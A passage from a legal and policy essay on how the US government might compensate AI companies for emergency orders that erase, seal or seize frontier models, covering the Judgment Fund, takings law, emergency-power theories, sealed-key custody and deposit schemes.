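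The fund makes payment more dependable for owners. In 2020 its payments rose from $1.5 billion to $14.2 billion, mostly because of payments to health insurers. The Affordable Care Act had promised to cover some of the insurers' losses from 2014 to 2016, but Congress later barred the health department from using its general funds to pay them. The Supreme Court held in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) that the government still owed the money, and the fund paid. An AI company with a final judgment could therefore expect to be paid even if Congress disliked it.

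An administration can also use the fund to pay people it wants to pay. This year the current administration agreed to pay about $1.9 billion from the fund to four companies giving up offshore wind leases, although no one had filed a lawsuit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted control of an AI company could try the same method, threatening a seizure and then "settling" with the founders for a generous sum, without Congress voting on the price or the takeover.

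Political anger quickly stopped another plan. In May the administration agreed to set up a $1.8 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" for people who said the government had persecuted them, as part of a deal to end the president's own claims against the government. Critics called it a slush fund for his allies. Homeland Security News Wire's *What Can Be Done About President Trump's Slush Fund?* reports that within weeks the acting attorney general told Congress the plan was dead. The money would have come from the Judgment Fund, so no agency's budget was at risk.

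*It’s time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund’s pockets*, by the Washington watchdog group CREW, proposes that agencies publish large payments 60 days in advance and get a judge to approve large settlements. It also lists a cap on payments as one option, and the administration would have to ask Congress for anything above it. A cap would make officials think harder before they signed an erasure order. It would also mean that an owner with a judgment above the cap had to wait for Congress to vote on payment, as owners did before 1956.

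### What $300 billion costs, and whom

Suppose the government erases a model and the owner claims $300 billion. The owner has a 40 percent chance of winning, the case takes ten years, and the court adds interest at 3 percent a year. The Treasury discounts future payments at 5 percent, meaning that it treats $105 due next year as costing $100 today. The expected cost in billions of dollars is:

300 × 0.40 × (1.03 ÷ 1.05)^10 ≈ 99

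The Treasury should therefore treat the erasure as costing about $99 billion, a third of the $300 billion claim. Doubt about the outcome reduces the expected cost by $180 billion, and delay reduces it by another $21 billion because the interest rate is lower than the discount rate.

The official who signed the order almost never pays. The Judgment Fund covers the compensation, and the study of prison cases found that even in the rare personal suits that succeed, the government nearly always pays for the official. After ten years the president has left office, and the bill arrives under a successor who may belong to the other party. A bill of $99 billion comes to a little over $700 per American household, which few voters would connect with an order signed a decade earlier.

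The claim is worth even less to the company that holds it. After losing its main product, the company might have to pay 12 percent to borrow, and at that rate the claim is worth about $52 billion today. Both sides would find any settlement between $52 billion and $99 billion attractive, so the government could cause a $300 billion loss and pay perhaps $70 billion for it.

If the owner refused to settle and won, the award with interest would come to about $403 billion, nearly seven times what the fund paid in 18 years. Congress could exclude the award from the fund, and no court could make it appropriate the money. The largest awards are therefore the least certain to be paid.

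### A price or a veto

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect what a person owns. Under a property rule, others can have it only if the owner agrees to sell. Under a liability rule, they can take it without consent at a price a court sets. The law applies a property rule to a thief and a liability rule to a careless driver who wrecks a car. The Fifth Amendment gives owners only a liability rule against a government with valid authority. An injunction against an illegal order works like a property rule, because the government then has to bargain or get a new law.

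Calabresi and Melamed defended liability rules for situations where bargaining would fail. Their example is a city that wants to build a park on land split among a thousand owners, each of whom has a reason to hold out for more. An AI company facing an emergency order is a single owner, so holdouts are less of a problem. The better argument for a liability rule here is that a president who believes a model is attacking hospitals can't spend a month bargaining.

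How well a liability rule protects owners depends on the price it sets. In the $300 billion example, the government buys at a two-thirds discount. If it wants control rather than destruction, the discount could be even larger. Porcaro notes that control is separate from most of the money at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic, since the nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26 percent of its stock but appoints the whole board. If the courts accepted a low price for such control rights, having to pay would restrain a government least where it stood to gain the most power.

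### Acting first and answering later

Some scholars think officials in an emergency should be restrained by judgment afterward rather than by limits that courts set in advance. Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), argued that officials may sometimes have to break the law in an extreme crisis, provided that they openly admit what they did. The public then decides whether to ratify it. Voters can reelect the official, Congress can reimburse him for damages he had to pay, and a jury can acquit him, but each can also refuse. The official doesn't know in advance what they will decide, and Gross expects this uncertainty to stop him from acting unless he is sure the danger is serious.

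Captain Little's case worked much like this, since a court held him liable and Congress chose to pay. Much of that process is no longer available, because federal officials are now immune from most damages suits and presidents from any over their official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The remaining checks are mostly impeachment and elections, and a second-term president can't run again. Gross's view also depends on the public being able to find out what happened. In the control example, the administrators would hold the company's records, including any that showed the seizure was unnecessary.

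In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner, the son of Judge Richard Posner, and Adrian Vermeule argued that courts should defer more to the executive in emergencies. They wrote that only the executive has the secret information and speed that an emergency requires, and that judges who second-guess it lose time without improving the decision. They doubted that officials panic more than judges do, or that emergency powers generally outlast the emergency. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they added that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do, which is close to Levinson's view.

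Their point about speed is hard to answer in the 24-hour erasure example, but their confidence that things return to normal is less convincing there, because an erased model does not come back. Even a judge who defers to the president's opinion that the danger was real can still hold that the public, not the owner, should bear the cost of removing it.

### Why a government might want to pay

Payment can also help a government in an emergency. Only the company's own engineers may know where every copy of a model is. An owner who expects no payment has a reason to hide a copy, which is the worst result for a government that fears the model. Promptly paying a fair price might be the cheapest way to prevent this, because an owner who expects it has a reason to give officials the full list. Other companies would also watch how the first case ended. If a lab reported that its newest model could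 attack power grids and then lost the model without compensation, the next lab would test less or keep quiet about its results.

This is in tension with the 1984 result that full payment encourages risky building. A compromise would be to pay a cooperative company what the model cost to train. In the earlier hypothetical case, that would be $5 billion for a model with a market value of $100 billion, which is too little to make recklessness profitable but enough to reward honesty. A court probably couldn't limit an owner with a valid takings claim to that sum, but the government could still offer it immediately to owners whose claims are doubtful.

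Heavy liability can also deter justified action. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $8 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $400 billion, so erasing the model is justified even if the model is worth $300 billion. An agency that had to pay the $300 billion from its own budget might wait, because waiting would cost it nothing. If the disaster came, the government could invoke the exception for policy decisions against the victims' suits. The agency would then pay for acting but not for failing to act. This is a good reason not to make officials pay personally, and a reason to be careful about charging the full amount to one department.

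### Losses that no owner can claim

Even a government that paid every owner in full would leave out some of the largest losses, because emergency orders also hurt people who aren't owners. On the evening of June 12, 2026, for example, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and had seen that method used to find only a few minor software flaws that were already known.

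Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everybody because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable returned the next day. The commerce secretary wrote that the company had taken steps to address the risks, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*, which also mentions reports that the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

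Anthropic had objected to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* (2026). Those people lost the service for more than two weeks, and under *Omnia* even businesses with signed contracts had no plausible claim for compensation. If officials had erased the weights, customers would have lost the model permanently and still had no plausible claim.

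Other AI companies can lose as well. In the control example, a defense contractor gets a competitor's best model and training methods without paying for the years of research behind them, so those bidding against it for contracts face a far stronger opponent. The government has taken nothing from these companies, so they have no claim to compensation, although some might try to challenge the award of a particular contract.

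The public also has an interest in keeping power divided. A government that runs a leading AI company can use the model on its critics, deny it to its opponents, and exempt the company from rules that others have to follow. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash (2026) argues that governments are already gaining this kind of influence through share stakes, subsidies, purchasing and export controls, without seizing anything. He warns of conflicts when one government is shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once, and recommends that a separate public fund hold any stake, with limited voting rights.

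No citizen can sue over this loss, because federal courts don't hear complaints about an injury that everyone shares equally. Paying the owners doesn't reduce it. If founders happily sold control to the president for $1 trillion, the public would be as badly off as if he had seized it. Calabresi and Melamed put rights that the law forbids even a willing owner to sell, such as a person's freedom, in a separate category. Unrestricted government control of a frontier AI company might belong there, or at least Congress might require its own vote before any such sale. Kalash's limit on voting rights is a milder restriction of the same kind.

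### Keeping a copy

If having to pay later restrains officials so little, it makes more sense to design emergency orders that do less permanent damage. The simplest change is for the order to require a sealed copy rather than leave that to a judge. Engineers would encrypt the weights, delete the readable copies, and split the key into five parts with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three parts can rebuild the key, but two reveal nothing about it. The court, the company, the agency and two independent trustees could each hold one part. If the danger proved real, three of them could destroy their parts, and nobody could ever run the model again.

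A sealed copy of the model also preserves evidence, because testers could examine it under guard to find out whether the model could have done what officials feared. Erasing the model destroys the best evidence of whether the erasure was necessary, and the owner's compensation may depend on that.

The choice between sealing and erasing is hardest when the weights themselves are dangerous, for instance because they could help a thief make a biological weapon. Sealed weights could still be stolen by someone who gets both the file and enough of the key. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the order is a mistake and the model is worth $300 billion. Sealing instead of erasing then saves $120 billion on average, provided that investigators clear the model quickly. If a theft would do $10 trillion of damage and has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected harm is $100 billion, and sealing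 is slightly better. If the chance is 2 percent, erasing is better. Nobody could estimate these chances so precisely, but the calculation shows that the choice depends mostly on how secure the sealed copy is.

After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories gave up or destroyed their stocks of the virus until only two declared collections remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Assembly recommended destroying those by 1999, then repeatedly postponed the deadline, partly because scientists wanted the virus for research on vaccines and drugs. Both collections still exist, which is reassuring about long-term storage but suggests that officials who seal an AI model temporarily may never decide what to do with it.

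### Custody with an end date

Temporary custody can handle both hypothetical cases. The government would take charge of the weights or the company for, say, 14 days, and custody would then lapse unless a judge extended it. A judge has to make that decision because presidents rarely end emergencies on their own. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the national emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

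In the control example, the order should also limit what the administrators can do. They could stop the company from releasing a model, but they could not dismiss researchers, copy the weights or give trade secrets to a contractor. A court could then return the company in roughly the condition it was in when the government took control. The Dutch minister's order over Nexperia worked roughly this way, though the court measures that followed did not.

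When a model's weights are dangerous, safe custody depends on who holds them. The Defense Department could guard a disk better than a federal court could, but it is also the agency most likely to want to run the model stored on it. There would be less reason to distrust a trustee without the computers to run a frontier model, but such a trustee would be easier to rob. One option is for the military to guard the building while the court and the trustees keep the key.

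A model loses value while it is idle, so custody costs its owner money even when it ends on time. The June order did limited harm partly because it lasted only about two and a half weeks. A year-long sealing order could cost the owner most of the model's value, perhaps without compensation.

### Money on the table

Requiring a deposit could make a government bear some of the cost sooner. Under the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, the government can take title to land on the day it files a court case if it deposits its own estimate of the price. The owner can usually draw on the deposit while the court decides the full amount. Congress could require a similar deposit for AI models. A deposit of 10 percent on a $300 billion claim would be $30 billion, roughly 3 percent of the Pentagon's yearly budget. The secretary would have to cancel other programs or ask Congress for the money, and members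 whose districts lost work on canceled programs would demand an explanation. According to Levinson's theory, officials will notice that political pressure.

The agency would be tempted to estimate low, as it can with land. In a true emergency it might be unable to find $30 billion in 24 hours, so the deposit should be due some weeks after the order, with the model sealed in the meantime. If the weights turn out to be as dangerous as officials feared, the owner should have to return the money, because otherwise the deposit would reward a lab for building a model no one could safely keep.

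Fixed valuation procedures would shorten the dispute over the price. Existing examples include the statutes that pay an owner 75 percent of the president's figure immediately, and the arbitration over Monsanto's data. Alternatively, each developer could declare the value of its model every year and pay a small fee on that amount. At 0.1 percent, a developer that declared $100 billion would owe $100 million a year. The fee would discourage developers from declaring too much, and they would have reason not to declare too little because the government could seize the model at the declared value. *Radical Markets* (2018), by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, proposed a tax of this kind for property in general.

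With a declared price, a president would know in advance exactly what a takeover would cost, which is a drawback for anyone worried about government power. A declared price also works badly for a model later found to be dangerous. A buyer who knew that the model could help make a biological weapon, and that its owner would be liable for the results, might pay nothing, so a price declared before anyone knew would be far too high. An appraiser would have to set a new one, based on tests of the sealed copy.

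Besides requiring compensation, a statute can make officials justify an emergency action. Congress could require the president to publish a signed finding within two days, naming the evidence and the less drastic measures he rejected, and could end any custody after 30 days unless both houses voted to continue it. These steps would be easy for an official with strong evidence, but one acting on a guess or a grudge would have to risk his reputation. They would work poorly if Congress were as frightened as the president, and a vote to continue custody could give a bad order some legitimacy.

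### What the labs have promised

Some developers already keep old models. In November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It cited research, users who value older models, and the possible interests of the models themselves, not protection from the government. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a farewell message on social media, rather than in a policy, that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for historians. Other leading developers don't appear to have published a commitment as specific as Anthropic's.

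None of these statements would stop an emergency order. A company's promise to preserve its weights is no defense to a lawful order to erase them, and its engineers would also have to delete any archive the company controls. Anthropic's promise would also end with the company, so the archive could be lost if a takeover led to liquidation.

The promises do show that keeping a copy costs little, since even a very large model fits on a few disks. A lab could go further and deposit an encrypted copy with an independent trustee before any emergency, under terms agreed with the government. A judge would then have a copy to protect on the first evening, and officials would know where it was. A lab that hid a backup from them would commit a crime and confirm their worst suspicions. Models whose developers have published the weights need no such arrangement, because thousands of people hold copies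 and no order could reach them all.
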